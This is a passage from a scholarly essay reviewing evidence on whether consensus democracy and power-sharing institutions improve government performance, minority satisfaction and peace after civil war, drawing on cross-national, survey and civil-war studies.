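A move of one standard deviation towards consensus democracy adds only 1.1 points to government capability, with a range from 1.9 points worse to 4.1 points better. Transparency showed no clear effect, and participation was higher only where consensus institutions were combined with a middling amount of decentralisation. The theory had predicted that Sweden's type would also govern more effectively. It didn't, perhaps partly because the capability score includes factors such as military interference in politics, which hardly varies among established democracies. The result fits Lijphart's cautious claim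 that majoritarian democracies don't govern better, but gives little support to the stronger claim that they govern worse.

A larger sample gives similar results. Bernauer and Vatter's *Empirical Patterns of Democracy and Government Performance* covers sixty-one democracies from 1990 to 2010 and found that concentrating power did not make governments more effective. Countries that shared power among parties and in cabinets had lower economic inequality, but their policies for integrating migrants differed little from those of other countries. Formal checks such as second chambers had no clear effect, as Lijphart also found. *Power Diffusion and Democracy* (Bernauer and Vatter, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and again linked proportional power-sharing to lower income inequality, but concluded that no simple institutional solution exists for all of society's problems.

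The inequality result is useful because the 2019 book's measure of power-sharing leaves out corporatism, the part of Lijphart's package that critics think may account for the package's benefits. The measure combines election results, the number of parties, the type of cabinet and the strength of parliament. A high score therefore doesn't just reflect strong unions, although coordinated wage bargaining in the same countries could still be what reduces inequality.

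The book's theory is that sharing power encourages politicians to listen to and persuade one another, which leads to better decisions. Bernauer and Vatter acknowledge that they assume this step and do not measure it. Their later update to 2022 covers institutions but not performance, so it can't show whether the inequality result still holds. It does show that democracies have become more alike since 1990, mostly by moving towards proportional power-sharing, although members of the European Union have recently drifted the other way. If democracies keep converging, future researchers will have less variation to study.

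All these studies look for one average effect, but the best institutions may depend on the society. Doorenspleet and Pellikaan (2013), in *Which type of democracy performs best?*, sorted democracies into eight types by electoral system, whether the state is centralised, and whether the society is homogeneous. The electoral system mattered for good governance in both kinds of society. Centralised states did best in homogeneous societies, and decentralised states did best in heterogeneous ones. This might explain why the federal-unitary dimension shows so little effect on average, since a benefit from decentralisation in Belgium could cancel out a harm in Denmark. However, dividing countries into eight groups leaves few in each, and deeply divided countries may decentralise because they are already in trouble.

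### Constitutions that guarantee groups a share of power

Bochsler and Juon (2021), in *Power-sharing and the quality of democracy*, studied seventy democracies between 1990 and 2016, but they tested something closer to consociational democracy. Their index counts formal rules in constitutions and electoral laws, such as government posts reserved for ethnic groups, group vetoes, supermajority requirements and proportional elections. A country does not score higher because its parties choose to form broad coalitions. High-scoring countries include Bosnia, Kosovo, North Macedonia, South Africa, Belgium and Switzerland.

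Critics of such constitutions predict that they will serve the main ethnic groups while women and smaller minorities lose out, that party leaders will divide control of the state among themselves, and that vetoes will paralyse the government. Bochsler and Juon turned these criticisms into ten hypotheses and tested them against the Democracy Barometer's individual indicators, controlling for wealth, oil exports, ethnic diversity, recent conflict, region and country size.

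Most of the predicted harms did not appear. Ethnic minorities had more places in government, as intended, and women had more seats in parliament. Civil society groups such as unions and environmental organisations were no less active, and governments were no worse at implementing their decisions. Power-sharing constitutions promised more freedom of speech, religion and association, although people did not clearly enjoy more of these freedoms in practice.

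The critics were partly right. Governments changed less often, people demonstrated and went on strike less, and courts and central banks were less independent. The last result contrasts with Lijphart's picture of consensus democracy, which includes independent courts and central banks. Leaders who share power under a negotiated settlement have a reason to dislike judges who can undo it.

The two main kinds of power-sharing also had different results. Corporate power-sharing names the groups in advance, as Bosnia's constitution does by reserving its three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. Liberal power-sharing leaves it to voters to decide which groups matter. Only the corporate kind was linked to ethnic minorities' representation, and that link was strong. Women's representation was linked only to the liberal kind, though the corporate kind was not linked to fewer women in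 parliament.

In this sample, people in Switzerland and Belgium perceive relatively little corruption, while people in North Macedonia, South Africa, Bosnia and Kosovo perceive a great deal, so we can learn little about any one country from the lack of an overall effect on corruption. Data on government capability and transparency are also missing for several Balkan countries, which are where one would look for paralysis. The finding about implementing decisions doesn't cover the worst kind of deadlock, in which there is no decision to implement, as when Belgium went 541 days without a new government in 2010 and 2011.

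Bochsler and Juon don't claim to have found causes, because most of the countries had the same rules throughout the period. North Macedonia is an exception. It expanded power-sharing after a peace agreement in 2001, and minorities' share of parliamentary seats then rose, as did women's, gradually. Its courts lacked independence before and after the change, which suggests that power-sharing wasn't the cause. The sample includes only established democracies and leaves out Cyprus, whose power-sharing rules stopped operating in 1964. It can therefore show how democracies with power-sharing differ from others, but not how often power-sharing breaks down.

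### Electoral rules, budgets and growth

Economists have mostly studied one part of consensus democracy, the electoral system. The best-known work is *The Economic Effects of Constitutions* (2003) by Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini. As its *Introduction and overview* explains, they used average outcomes in the 1990s for eighty-five democracies and yearly data for sixty democracies from 1960 to 1998. Countries with majoritarian elections had smaller governments, less welfare spending and smaller budget deficits than countries with proportional elections. *Constitutional Rules and Fiscal Policy Outcomes* (Persson and Tabellini 2004) reported the same pattern for the size of government and of welfare programs.

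People disagree about how large a welfare state should be, but persistent deficits are harder to defend. The finding on deficits is therefore probably the best evidence in the literature for a majoritarian advantage in governing. It seems to contradict Lijphart's result on budgets, but his result was not statistically significant, and in Giuliani's re-analysis the consensus package without corporatism also pointed towards worse budgets. Proportional elections and coalitions may therefore make budgets harder to control, and coordinated bargaining may make them easier to control.

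Some findings suggest how this could happen. In proportional and parliamentary democracies, government spending rose as a share of the economy during recessions and did not fall back in good times. Welfare programs also grew around elections, but only under proportional rules. Persson (2003), in *Consequences of Constitutions*, found that proportional elections raise spending indirectly, by changing the party system and the type of government. That makes coalitions more responsible for the increase than the voting system itself. A plausible reason is that each coalition party defends its own programs, while voters blame no single party for total spending.

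The results on corruption don't favor either system. Corruption was lower where districts elected more legislators, which makes it easier for new parties to enter parliament, and where voters chose individual candidates instead of party lists. Proportional systems usually have the first feature and majoritarian systems the second, but Finland and Ireland have both, since they elect several members per district and let voters choose among candidates. These findings are more useful for designing an electoral system than knowing which broad type does better on average.

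Countries don't choose their electoral systems at random, which complicates all these comparisons. Persson and Tabellini tried several remedies. They used matching, which compares each country with similar countries that use the other system. They also used instrumental variables, including when a country adopted its constitution, its distance from the equator and how many of its people speak English or another European language. The economist Daron Acemoglu objected in a 2005 review essay that factors like these could affect policy in other ways. For example, European languages and distance from the equator partly reflect colonial history, so they share its weakness as an instrument. His objection is convincing, so although the correlation between proportional elections and deficits is well documented, its cause remains uncertain.

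Evidence on growth is more favorable to proportional elections. Lijphart's data covered too few countries and years to show which type of democracy grows faster. In 2011 the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen used data on more than a hundred countries, some of it going back to the nineteenth century, and found that democracies with proportional or partly proportional elections grew faster than those with plurality or majority elections. He suggested that proportional systems reward policies with broad benefits, such as education and secure property rights, over favors to particular districts. The same doubt applies to his study, since prosperous and orderly countries might be more likely to adopt proportional elections, but proportional elections seem unlikely to slow growth much.

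### When a country or town changes its rules

A change of electoral system allows a better test, but few national democracies have made one. The most useful case is New Zealand, which switched from plurality to largely proportional elections in 1996.

A simple comparison of New Zealand before and after 1996 would also include the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Pfeil's *Electoral system change and spending* therefore uses the synthetic control method. The researcher builds an artificial New Zealand from a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracks the real country before the reform. Any gap that opens between the two afterward is an estimate of the reform's effect. Suppose social spending was 18 percent of national income in both before the reform, and ten years later it was 20 percent in the real country and 18 percent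 in the artificial one. The estimated effect would be two percentage points.

The estimate for New Zealand was close to that, at 2.08 points more social spending, and was statistically significant. Pfeil also studied Japan, which moved from a majoritarian to a mixed system in 1996, and Italy, which replaced proportional elections with a mixed system in 1994 and returned to them in 2006. The estimated effects on social spending were 0.45 points for Japan's reform and 0.42 and 1.53 points for Italy's two, none of them significant. New Zealand's reform was the most complete of the four, so a larger effect there makes sense. The estimates for total spending were between 2.13 and 3.36 points, but the statistical evidence was weak.

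This supports the idea that proportional elections help to cause the larger welfare states that Lijphart found in consensus democracies, rather than a generous culture producing both. New Zealand's culture did not suddenly change in 1996, but voters had become angry about market reforms that governments of both main parties had pushed through in the previous decade. That anger helped the proportional system win a referendum in 1993, and it might have led to more social spending under the old system too. Synthetic control can't rule this out, because the comparison countries had not been through the same experience.

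Switzerland offers more cases, since its cantons adopted proportional representation at different times. *How do electoral systems affect fiscal policy?* follows them from 1890 to 2000. After the change, cantons spent more on education and welfare and less on things like roads that politicians can direct to particular districts. There was little sign that total spending grew. This differs from Persson and Tabellini's finding and suggests that part of the gap in government size between countries has another cause.

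In the cantonal study, turnout also rose after the reforms, left-wing parties won more seats, and the number of parties grew by about 0.66. The changes in who sat in parliament explained at most 40 percent of the effect on spending. The rest may have come from incentives, because a politician who needs votes from across a canton gains less from a new road in one valley. The timing of the reforms is a possible problem here too, since a growing workers' movement, for instance, could have won both proportional elections and better schools. Still, the study is among the better evidence that the electoral system itself changes policy, because it compares places that share a national government and much of their history.

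New Zealand and the Swiss cantons changed how they elected parliaments, whereas several Austrian states changed which parties must be in the government. For much of the postwar period, most Austrian states were required to give every sizeable party seats in the state cabinet. Salzburg and Tyrol abolished this requirement in the late 1990s but kept proportional elections, so comparing them with states that kept it could separate the effect of all-party government from the effect of the electoral system. The comparison is limited because Austria has only nine states, and because Salzburg and Tyrol both went on to have coalition governments, which means it contrasts very broad coalitions with narrower ones.

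Towns are far more numerous, and in some countries a town's population determines the voting system for its council. For many years, France used a majoritarian system for towns with fewer than 3,500 people and a partly proportional one for larger towns. A town of 3,490 is much like a town of 3,510, so if their results differ sharply, the voting system is a likely reason. Researchers call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. The political scientist Andrew Eggers applied it to French towns in 2015 and found slightly higher turnout under the proportional system. This agrees with the Swiss results and with Lijphart's shakier finding that consensus democracies have higher turnout.

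The French case is a weak test of consensus government, however, because the larger towns give half of the council seats to the winning list before dividing the rest proportionally, so the winner nearly always has a majority and can govern alone. Comparisons around a population threshold can also mislead when other rules change at the same threshold, such as the mayor's salary or the size of the council, because any of these changes could explain a difference in results. The findings also may not apply to cities or nations, since the design compares only towns close to the threshold.

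## Surveys of minorities and election losers

Average satisfaction with democracy can be high in a country where one group is deeply unhappy with it. Lijphart's national averages would hide this, and so might his use of women's representation as a proxy for minority representation. He calls women a political rather than a numerical minority and quotes the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who thought that what we know about women's representation should also apply to ethnic and racial minorities.

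That assumption is doubtful, because women's share of seats is no guide to whether a minority can win seats. Women are about half the voters in nearly every district, whereas a minority might be 4 percent of the population, concentrated in one region or scattered across the country. Under plurality elections, a minority that small can usually win seats only if it is concentrated. Under proportional elections with a 5 percent threshold, a party that relied on that minority alone would win no seats, wherever its voters lived.

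Bochsler and Juon linked ethnic minorities' representation only to corporate power-sharing and women's representation only to liberal power-sharing. Anyone who used women's representation as a proxy for minorities' in that study would therefore have misjudged both kinds of power-sharing.

Surveys can do better if they record which party people support or which ethnic group they belong to.

### The winner-loser gap

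The winner-loser gap is the difference in satisfaction with democracy, or in trust in political institutions, between people whose side won an election and people whose side lost. Most studies count someone as a winner if the party they supported entered the government. The table shows three imaginary countries, each with 55 percent of voters as winners.

| Imaginary country | Winners satisfied | Losers satisfied | National average | Gap |
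|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 61.0% | 20 points |
| B | 64% | 58% | 61.3% | 6 points |
| C | 54% | 50% | 52.2% | 4 points |

Countries A and B have almost the same average, although the gap between election winners and losers is far larger in A. A smaller gap is not always better. Country C has the smallest gap of the three, but its losers are no happier than A's and its winners are much less happy.

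Anderson and Guillory's *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy* (1997) was the pioneering study of how institutions affect the gap in satisfaction between election winners and losers. It combined Lijphart's scores with data from a Eurobarometer opinion poll covering eleven European democracies in late 1990. The usual question in such polls is whether people are very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with the way democracy works in their country. Losers were less satisfied than winners, but they were more satisfied in consensus democracies than in majoritarian ones. Winners were most satisfied in the most majoritarian systems.

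In the 1999 edition of his book, Lijphart used these results to estimate that the gap was more than 16 percentage points smaller in a typical consensus democracy than in a typical majoritarian one. *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (van der Meer and Kern, 2019) reports that Lijphart considered the gap a more sensitive measure than the overall number of satisfied people.

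The gap narrows partly because winners are less satisfied, so consensus democracy seems to trade some of the winners' satisfaction for the losers'. The trade looks better when there are more losers. If only 35 percent of voters had backed the winner, as in Britain in 2005, going from A's satisfaction rates to B's would raise the national average from 57.0 to 60.1 percent. The estimate is shaky, however, because the study compares only eleven political systems, even though thousands of people answered the poll.

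Losing an election should hurt less in a consensus democracy, because losers keep some influence over policy and are more likely to have someone speaking for them in parliament. The UK Independence Party won 12.6 percent of the vote in 2015 and the Sweden Democrats won 12.8 percent in 2014. Neither party entered government, but the Sweden Democrats got 14 percent of the seats, while the UK Independence Party got less than 0.2 percent. Christopher Anderson and colleagues found in 2005 that losers' support for the political system dropped most sharply after a second consecutive defeat, which is worrying for any group that can expect to lose every time.

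### Two decades of mixed results

Later studies support consensus democracy less than Lijphart's estimate suggests. Of those that van der Meer and Kern reviewed, about half a dozen found higher satisfaction or trust in consensus democracies, seven found it on only some measures, six found no significant effect, and two found that majoritarian democracies did better. Counting studies is a crude way to weigh evidence, especially when many of them use the same countries, but if the advantage were large and general, more of them should have found it.

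In one of the two unfavorable studies, Kees Aarts and Jacques Thomassen (2008) used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which adds the same questions to national election surveys in many countries. They found that people were less satisfied in consensus democracies. But people in majoritarian democracies rated their systems lower on accountability, the supposed strength of one-party government. Ratings of responsiveness, the supposed strength of consensus democracy, hardly differed. Given these ratings, it is unclear why people in consensus democracies were less satisfied.

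The timing of the surveys may partly explain why studies disagree. Studies based on these election surveys tend to find no advantage for consensus democracy, or a disadvantage, while studies based on other surveys are more favorable to it. Elections temporarily raise satisfaction and trust, so van der Meer and Kern suggest that people may judge their system differently around elections than between them. This could explain the difference only if elections raise satisfaction more in majoritarian democracies than in consensus ones, which remains to be tested.

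Another possibility is that only some consensus institutions matter. In a 2012 study, Bernauer and Vatter split Lijphart's executives-parties dimension into two parts. Broad coalitions combined with direct democracy, such as referendums, were associated with higher satisfaction and a smaller winner-loser gap. The other part, which includes proportional elections, was associated with neither, which counts against Lijphart's advice to adopt proportional elections. Direct democracy isn't among his ten measures, so referendums may partly explain the favorable result.

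The same two researchers later reached a different answer when they studied sixty-one democracies between 1990 and 2015. The University of Bern's *Shared power, more satisfied people* reports that people in proportional systems rated the way their democracy worked more highly than people in countries where the government held most of the power. But turnout was higher in majoritarian and centralised systems, which contradicts Lijphart's finding. The later study covers many more countries, so it is the better guide to average satisfaction, but an average can't show whether election losers were the ones who benefited.

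The studies also disagree about the gap itself. Anderson and colleagues found in 2005 that proportional elections, federalism and more veto players all changed its size. Two other studies found that proportionality made no difference. Sung Min Han and Eric Chang (2016) found that the effect of consensus institutions disappeared after they accounted for economic inequality. But if power-sharing reduces inequality, as Bernauer and Vatter's data suggest it might, then holding inequality constant removes part of the effect Han and Chang were trying to measure. Controlling for corruption could cause the same problem, because corruption is the strongest predictor of differences in trust between countries and Lijphart found less of it in consensus democracies.

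Disagreement about who counts as a winner may explain some of the confusion. The winner is obvious when one party governs, but a voter's party may join a coalition after losing half its seats, and then give up the policy that the voter cared about. André Blais and colleagues (2017) found that people whose party was a junior partner in government were no more satisfied than people whose party merely had seats in parliament. Satisfaction depended on having a party in parliament and on having one that controlled the government. Proportional elections help more voters get a party into parliament, but under coalitions fewer voters have a party that controls the government. A four-party coalition might therefore produce far fewer satisfied winners than its share of the vote implies.

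Studying changes within one country avoids some of these problems. Susan Banducci and colleagues (1999) studied New Zealand's switch to proportional elections and found that voters considered the political system more responsive in 1996 than in 1993, but that trust in government didn't rise in the same way. This suggests the reform made people feel better heard but didn't much improve their opinion of the politicians in charge.

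The surveys support at most a modest advantage for consensus democracy. Van der Meer and Kern reach a similar conclusion and add that any effect is small compared with that of the quality of government. Kestilä-Kekkonen and Söderlund, in *Is It All about the Economy?*, note that earlier research generally found that economic performance was an important predictor of satisfaction and that majoritarian and consensus systems differed less than expected.

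### Do inclusive institutions satisfy ethnic minorities?

Findings about election losers may not carry over to ethnic minorities, who have less reason to expect that they will win next time.

*Satisfaction with Democracy in Post-Communist Multi-Ethnic Countries* (Ruiz Rufino, 2008) provides the most favorable evidence, using surveys from seven countries between 1997 and 2000. Minorities were more satisfied with democracy where elections were more proportional. They were also more satisfied in parliamentary systems where they were represented in the legislature than in presidential systems where they had no seat. Because the second comparison varies both representation and the type of system, we can't tell which made the difference. Seven countries that had recently left communism are also a narrow basis for a general rule. *Satisfaction with Democracy in Multi-ethnic Countries* (Ruiz-Rufino,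 2013) examines the question in multi-ethnic countries more broadly.

A larger study, *Can Institutions Build Unity in Multiethnic States?* (Elkins and Sides, 2007), was less encouraging. It examined attachment to the state, meaning identifying with the country and taking pride in it, across fifty-one multi-ethnic states. Minorities were generally less attached than majorities, although this varied a good deal between groups and countries. Federalism and proportional elections, the two remedies reformers most often recommend, had "at best mixed effects".

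These two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one measures satisfaction with democracy and the other measures attachment to the country. A Hungarian in Romania might think that Romanian democracy works well and still feel no pride in being a Romanian citizen. Satisfaction seems more relevant for someone who wants minorities to be treated fairly, while attachment probably matters more for someone worried about a country breaking up.

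Inequality between groups may also matter more than electoral rules. Gold (2012) found in African surveys that perceived economic and political inequalities between ethnic groups explained much of the variation in satisfaction with democracy. A proportional parliament would do little to change those perceptions if one region kept getting all the roads and government jobs.

### Included groups, excluded groups and majorities

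The most detailed work on grievances is by the political scientist Andreas Juon, who read constitutions from 180 countries and scored how much power each one gave to particular ethnic groups. In *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity* (2020), he combined these scores with large international surveys and inferred each respondent's likely ethnic group. His main outcome was whether people thought their group suffered discrimination. The African surveys, for example, asked how often the government treated the respondent's ethnic group unfairly, and the European ones asked whether the respondent belonged to a group that faced discrimination.

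Minorities with a guaranteed share of central government were less likely to feel discriminated against. In Juon's simplest model, moving a group from the bottom to the top of his index of such guarantees cuts the odds of feeling discriminated against by about 45 percent, which would lower a 40 percent chance to about 27 percent. That is a large difference, but it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and not even at that level once he accounts for how much power other minorities have. The true effect could be larger, because governments may be most willing to offer guarantees to the minorities that are already the angriest.

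Power-sharing rules that don't name particular groups (low barriers to entering government, supermajority requirements and ordinary federalism) had no robust effect on minorities' grievances. These are the rules that most resemble consensus democracy as Lijphart defines it, whereas the guarantees that seemed to reassure minorities belong to consociational democracy.

Guarantees for some groups can also create resentment in others. In an interview for Sciena's *Power-sharing and its side effects*, Juon described something like "inclusion envy", in which a minority resents its exclusion more when other minorities have a share of power. In Bosnia, for example, the offices reserved for the three main groups are closed to Jews and Roma. *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (2023) argues that minorities also compare themselves with members of the same ethnic group in other countries.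 On this view, a minority could gain power and still become more aggrieved if a neighboring group gained more.

The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it in the 2020 study is weak. Juon found higher grievances mainly among fairly large excluded groups, so small groups such as the Roma and Jews of Bosnia are not the best illustration. For central government, the estimate of how resentment grows with a group's size is no bigger than its standard error. The clearest result concerns regional autonomy, where resentment among larger excluded groups rose with education, although Juon had expected less educated people to react more strongly.

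Juon's statistical models suggest that guaranteed places for minorities in central government make some members of the majority feel discriminated against and dissatisfied with democracy. But in his simple averages, which control for less, members of dominant groups were less likely to feel discriminated against in countries with power-sharing.

More recent experiments make this backlash easier to believe. In *Representation and resentment*, Hlatky, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran survey experiments in Romania and Slovakia, which both have large Hungarian and Roma minorities. They varied which group gained representation, what kind it gained, and whether the minority or an ally had pushed for it. Every kind of representation caused some resentment among the majority, and resentment was strongest when the minority was politically mobilised and had won the gains itself.

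Because the researchers controlled what each participant read, they could show that the information caused the resentment, which comparisons between countries can't do. A reaction to a questionnaire may fade quickly, but the same study found a related pattern in real elections. Radical-right parties in Central and Eastern Europe did better where ethnic minorities held prestigious cabinet posts. The number of minority legislators predicted these parties' success much less reliably. Reserving a senior ministry for a minority could therefore reassure that minority but also strengthen the parties most hostile to it. A majority can resent fair treatment that it ought to accept, so this backlash doesn't justify keeping minorities out of government, but a survey of minorities alone will miss it.

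### What people are answering

Neither complaints of discrimination nor expressions of satisfaction prove how a group is actually treated. A minority that has never had power may expect little and say that it is fairly content. Inclusion envy, if it exists, would increase a group's grievances even though its own treatment had not changed. Surveys are still the best way to learn whether people feel that a system works for them. To find out whether it treats them decently, researchers also need evidence such as records of police stops, court judgments and access to schools.

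Runey and Kenny found that answers also depend on who is in power. Their *Diversity, Democracy and Politics Along Many Lines* reports surveys conducted in 2023 and early 2024 for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy. In Sierra Leone, respondents rated whether the latest national election had been free and fair on a scale from 0 to 4. The Mende, whose traditional party had just won, gave an average of 2.67, while the Temne, who mostly support its main rival, gave 1.60. Had the other party won, the two scores might well have been reversed. But the Temne also had real grounds for doubt, since election observers reported a serious lack of transparency in the counting of votes.

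Senegal is about as ethnically diverse as Sierra Leone, but its ethnic groups showed no such divide. Runey and Kenny attribute this to a long effort to build a shared civic identity. If they are right, someone who compared only the two countries' electoral systems would wrongly attribute the difference to those systems.

Minorities are also hard to define in surveys. Nearly two thirds of Black respondents in the United States did not describe themselves as belonging to a minority, while 15 percent of white respondents did. Only half of Indian Muslims called themselves a minority, although Muslims are about 14 percent of India's population. Studies that rely on how people describe themselves can therefore reach different conclusions about minorities in the same country than studies that rely on census categories.

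Small groups are hard to study. Sikhs make up 1.7 percent of India's population, so a representative sample of 1,000 Indians would include about 17 of them. If about half of them said they were satisfied, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points in either direction. Runey and Kenny sensibly report results only for groups with at least 50 respondents, but the margin for a group of 50 is still about 14 points. Researchers can fix this by interviewing extra members of small groups. International IDEA did so for people living in poverty, adding about 500 in each country, but not for ethnic or religious minorities.

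## Civil-war studies of power-sharing

Surveys can't settle whether power-sharing prevents war, because a minority can resent its treatment for decades without taking up arms. Lijphart's violence indicators can't settle it either, because they cover only lasting democracies and leave out India and Israel. Researchers who study civil war use a different set of countries, many of them poor and undemocratic, and ask the narrower question of whether a war begins or recurs. Most count any conflict between a government and an organised group that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, though some require 1,000 deaths. They pay a lot of attention to recurrence because it is common. About half of the countries that have had a civil war since 1945 have had at least two, according to a monograph by the political scientist David Mason.

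Power-sharing also means something different in much of this work. A dictator who gives ministries to the leaders of rival ethnic groups counts as sharing power, while a democracy with proportional elections may not. The evidence is therefore more relevant to consociational democracy than to consensus democracy.

### Three kinds of power-sharing

Much of the recent work sorts power-sharing into three kinds. *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, by Strøm, Gates and colleagues, set out this scheme and introduced a dataset of nineteen rules in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. Most of the rules come from constitutions and peace treaties.

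| Kind | Purpose | Examples of rules that count |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Guarantee groups a place in central government | Reserved cabinet posts and parliamentary seats, minority vetoes, armed forces open to all major groups |
| Dispersive | Divide authority among regions | Regional control of taxes, schools and police; elected regional governments |
| Constraining | Limit what any power-holder may do | Judicial review, long terms for judges, religious freedom, no serving officers in parliament |

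A factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to occur together, produced the same three groups. The indexes leave out proportional elections and parliamentary government, the two institutions that Lijphart recommends. They also give almost no weight to compulsory grand coalitions, the first of his consociational features, because such coalitions seldom appear alongside the other inclusive rules. A country with one-party cabinets can score high on constraint if its courts are strong, so a good result for constraining power-sharing is not evidence against majoritarian cabinets.

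Inclusive rules are most common in countries with a recent civil conflict, which fits their frequent use in peace settlements. Constraining rules are less common in these countries than in countries that have been at peace for longer.

### Settlements and victories

The first quantitative studies looked at wars that ended in a negotiated settlement. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) examined 38 settlements from 1945 to 1998, and all but one provided for power-sharing, as Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) recount in *Safeguarding Democracy*. Hartzell and Hoddie found that peace lasted longer when a settlement combined more kinds of power-sharing, such as political, military and territorial. With only one settlement that lacked power-sharing, they had little basis for judging whether it works better than none. Michaela Mattes and Burcu Savun (2009) studied 46 settlements and separated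 terms that reduce the parties' fear of each other from terms that make a return to war more costly. They found that power-sharing was also associated with longer peace.

Enemies who are ready to live together may sign fuller agreements than those who are not, so the number of provisions may partly measure goodwill. Researchers also disagree about what counts as power-sharing. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that James Fearon and David Laitin found only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie found more than thirty.

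Parties also fail to carry out many of their promises. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, cite an earlier finding that the parties carried out about 75 percent of the political pacts in peace agreements, 55 percent of the territorial ones and 34.5 percent of the military ones. Sambanis doubts that military pacts do much even when the parties honor them. In his view, merging rebels into the army mostly gives them jobs and doesn't protect them if the government turns on them.

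Other researchers reached much gloomier conclusions, which Wucherpfennig reviews in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*. Monica Duffy Toft (2010) compared settlements with outright victories and found that peace lasted longer after victories, especially when the rebels won. Two problems weaken this finding as an argument for letting wars run until one side wins. First, settlements start from a harder position, because enemies often negotiate when neither can win, and two armies that have fought to a standstill can both fight again, whatever their leaders sign. Second, the comparison begins when the war ends, so it leaves out everyone who dies while one side holds out for victory.

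Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild (2005) argued that power-sharing rarely brings a durable peace. Like Horowitz, they think guaranteed places for each group can deepen divisions. They prefer to divide power among several changing majorities, with strong checks and balances, rather than give it all to one. Joel Selway and Kharis Templeman (2012) found that consociational institutions made political violence worse, but several other cross-country studies found that power-sharing institutions reduced it.

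### Rules on paper and power in practice

The contradictions may arise partly because the studies lumped different rules together. In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016), Gates, Graham and colleagues tested the three kinds separately and found that only constraining power-sharing lowers the risk of civil war starting or recurring. They argue that rebel leaders need followers, and that ordinary people have less reason to join a rebellion when civil liberties and independent courts protect them, whereas a reserved ministry mainly benefits the politician who gets it. Strøm and colleagues, who all worked on that study too, add that inclusive rules seem to keep the peace only in countries that have recently had a conflict, and that dispersive rules do not promote peace.

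Bormann and colleagues compared what the rules require with what governments do. They took the rules from the same dataset and measured practice with Ethnic Power Relations, a database that records which ethnic groups have real influence in each country's executive. Their method, causal mediation analysis, splits the effect of a rule into the part that works through practice and the part that works in other ways. Suppose a rule raises the share of ethnic groups in government by 20 percentage points, and each 10 points lowers the yearly risk of war by 0.1 points. Practice then accounts for a reduction of 0.2 points. If the rule lowers the risk by 0.25 points in total, the remaining 0.05 comes from something else, such as a group's hope of future seats.

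Inclusive rules brought more groups into government but had no clear effect on ethnic civil war overall. Bormann and colleagues separated two types of war and found that the effects on them largely cancelled out. Rebellion by groups outside the government was less likely, because fewer groups were excluded, but war between partners inside the government was more likely, as happened in Lebanon.

Going from no inclusive rules to the full set raised the yearly probability of infighting by 0.023 percentage points and lowered that of a revolt by an excluded group by 0.017 points. In a hundred countries over a hundred years, that would mean about two more cases of infighting and two fewer revolts. These figures are rough because the sample contains only 15 cases of infighting and 35 revolts.

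Hardly any of the effect came from the rules themselves. When Bormann and colleagues instead treated practice as the cause and rules as the channel, they found that practice had an effect of its own. This fits countries like Switzerland, where parties share power by custom. It also exposes a weakness in any study that relies only on constitutions. Sambanis points out that the dataset of rules lists Cyprus among the leading examples of inclusive power-sharing from 1975 to 2010, although the island has been partitioned since 1974 and Turkish Cypriots have no part in its recognised government.

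Three researchers worked on both studies and regard the results as consistent, although Gates and colleagues found that inclusive rules don't prevent war, while Bormann and colleagues found that such rules change both who governs and who fights. Gates and colleagues estimated the total effect of a rule, and in the later study the total effect of inclusive rules is also close to zero. Bormann and colleagues didn't test constraining rules, so their results don't contradict the earlier finding that those rules work. Their sample is also narrower, covering only ethnic wars in countries where ethnicity matters in politics.

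The studies highlight different dangers. Gates and colleagues give constitution-writers a reason to start with courts and civil liberties, while the findings of Bormann and colleagues suggest that mediators should check that each group actually gets its ministries, and then worry about whether the new partners will turn on each other.

### Whether democracy survives

A country can avoid war and still lose its democracy. Between 1975 and 2015, 37 democracies broke down. Graham and colleagues used data on every democracy in that period to test whether a country's power-sharing rules predicted that it would still be a democracy five years later. They chose a five-year gap because governments often rewrite the rules during a crisis, and a last-minute reform could otherwise look like the cause of the collapse.

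Only constraining power-sharing helped democracies survive in general. The average democracy in the sample had a 95.1 percent chance of surviving five years, and one standard deviation more constraint raised that to 97.5 percent. This roughly halves the risk of breakdown, from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. If the rates held for twenty years, about 82 of every 100 average democracies would survive, compared with 90 of every 100 with the added constraint.

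The pattern differed in democracies that had ended a civil war within the previous ten years. The table shows how a democracy's estimated chance of surviving five years changes when each kind of power-sharing rises from a low level (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th).

| Kind of power-sharing | Democracies in general | After a civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Constraining | Clear benefit | 20.9 percent higher |
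| Inclusive | No clear effect | 8.3 percent higher |
| Dispersive | No clear effect | 19.7 percent lower |

Each kind of rule seems to guard against different threats. Constraining rules made military coups and violent protests less likely to end a democracy. Inclusive rules protected against leaders who seize extra power, presumably because rivals in the cabinet can anticipate this and object. Dispersive rules were associated with fewer coups but more democratic breakdowns through renewed civil war.

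Lijphart's comparison could not have picked up this benefit of strong courts, because it covers only democracies that lasted.

Politicians who intend to keep democracy may also be the ones who set up independent courts, so their intentions, rather than the courts, could explain why democracy survives. To address this, Graham and colleagues controlled for civil liberties and for the legislature's power over the executive, and repeated the test on ten sets of fragile democracies, including the poorest and the newest. Constraining power-sharing predicted survival in all ten. They also used instrumental variables such as colonial history and an English legal heritage, though these could affect democracy in ways other than through power-sharing.

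The estimates for post-war democracies are much less reliable because they rest on only 31 periods of democracy. When Sambanis replaced the conflict data with a list of civil wars he had helped compile, different countries counted as post-war and the estimated effects of power-sharing changed greatly. Graham and colleagues had found stable results using other definitions of a post-war country, but they hadn't tried that list. The general finding about constraints is more trustworthy than the ranking of the three kinds of power-sharing after a war.

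### Regional autonomy

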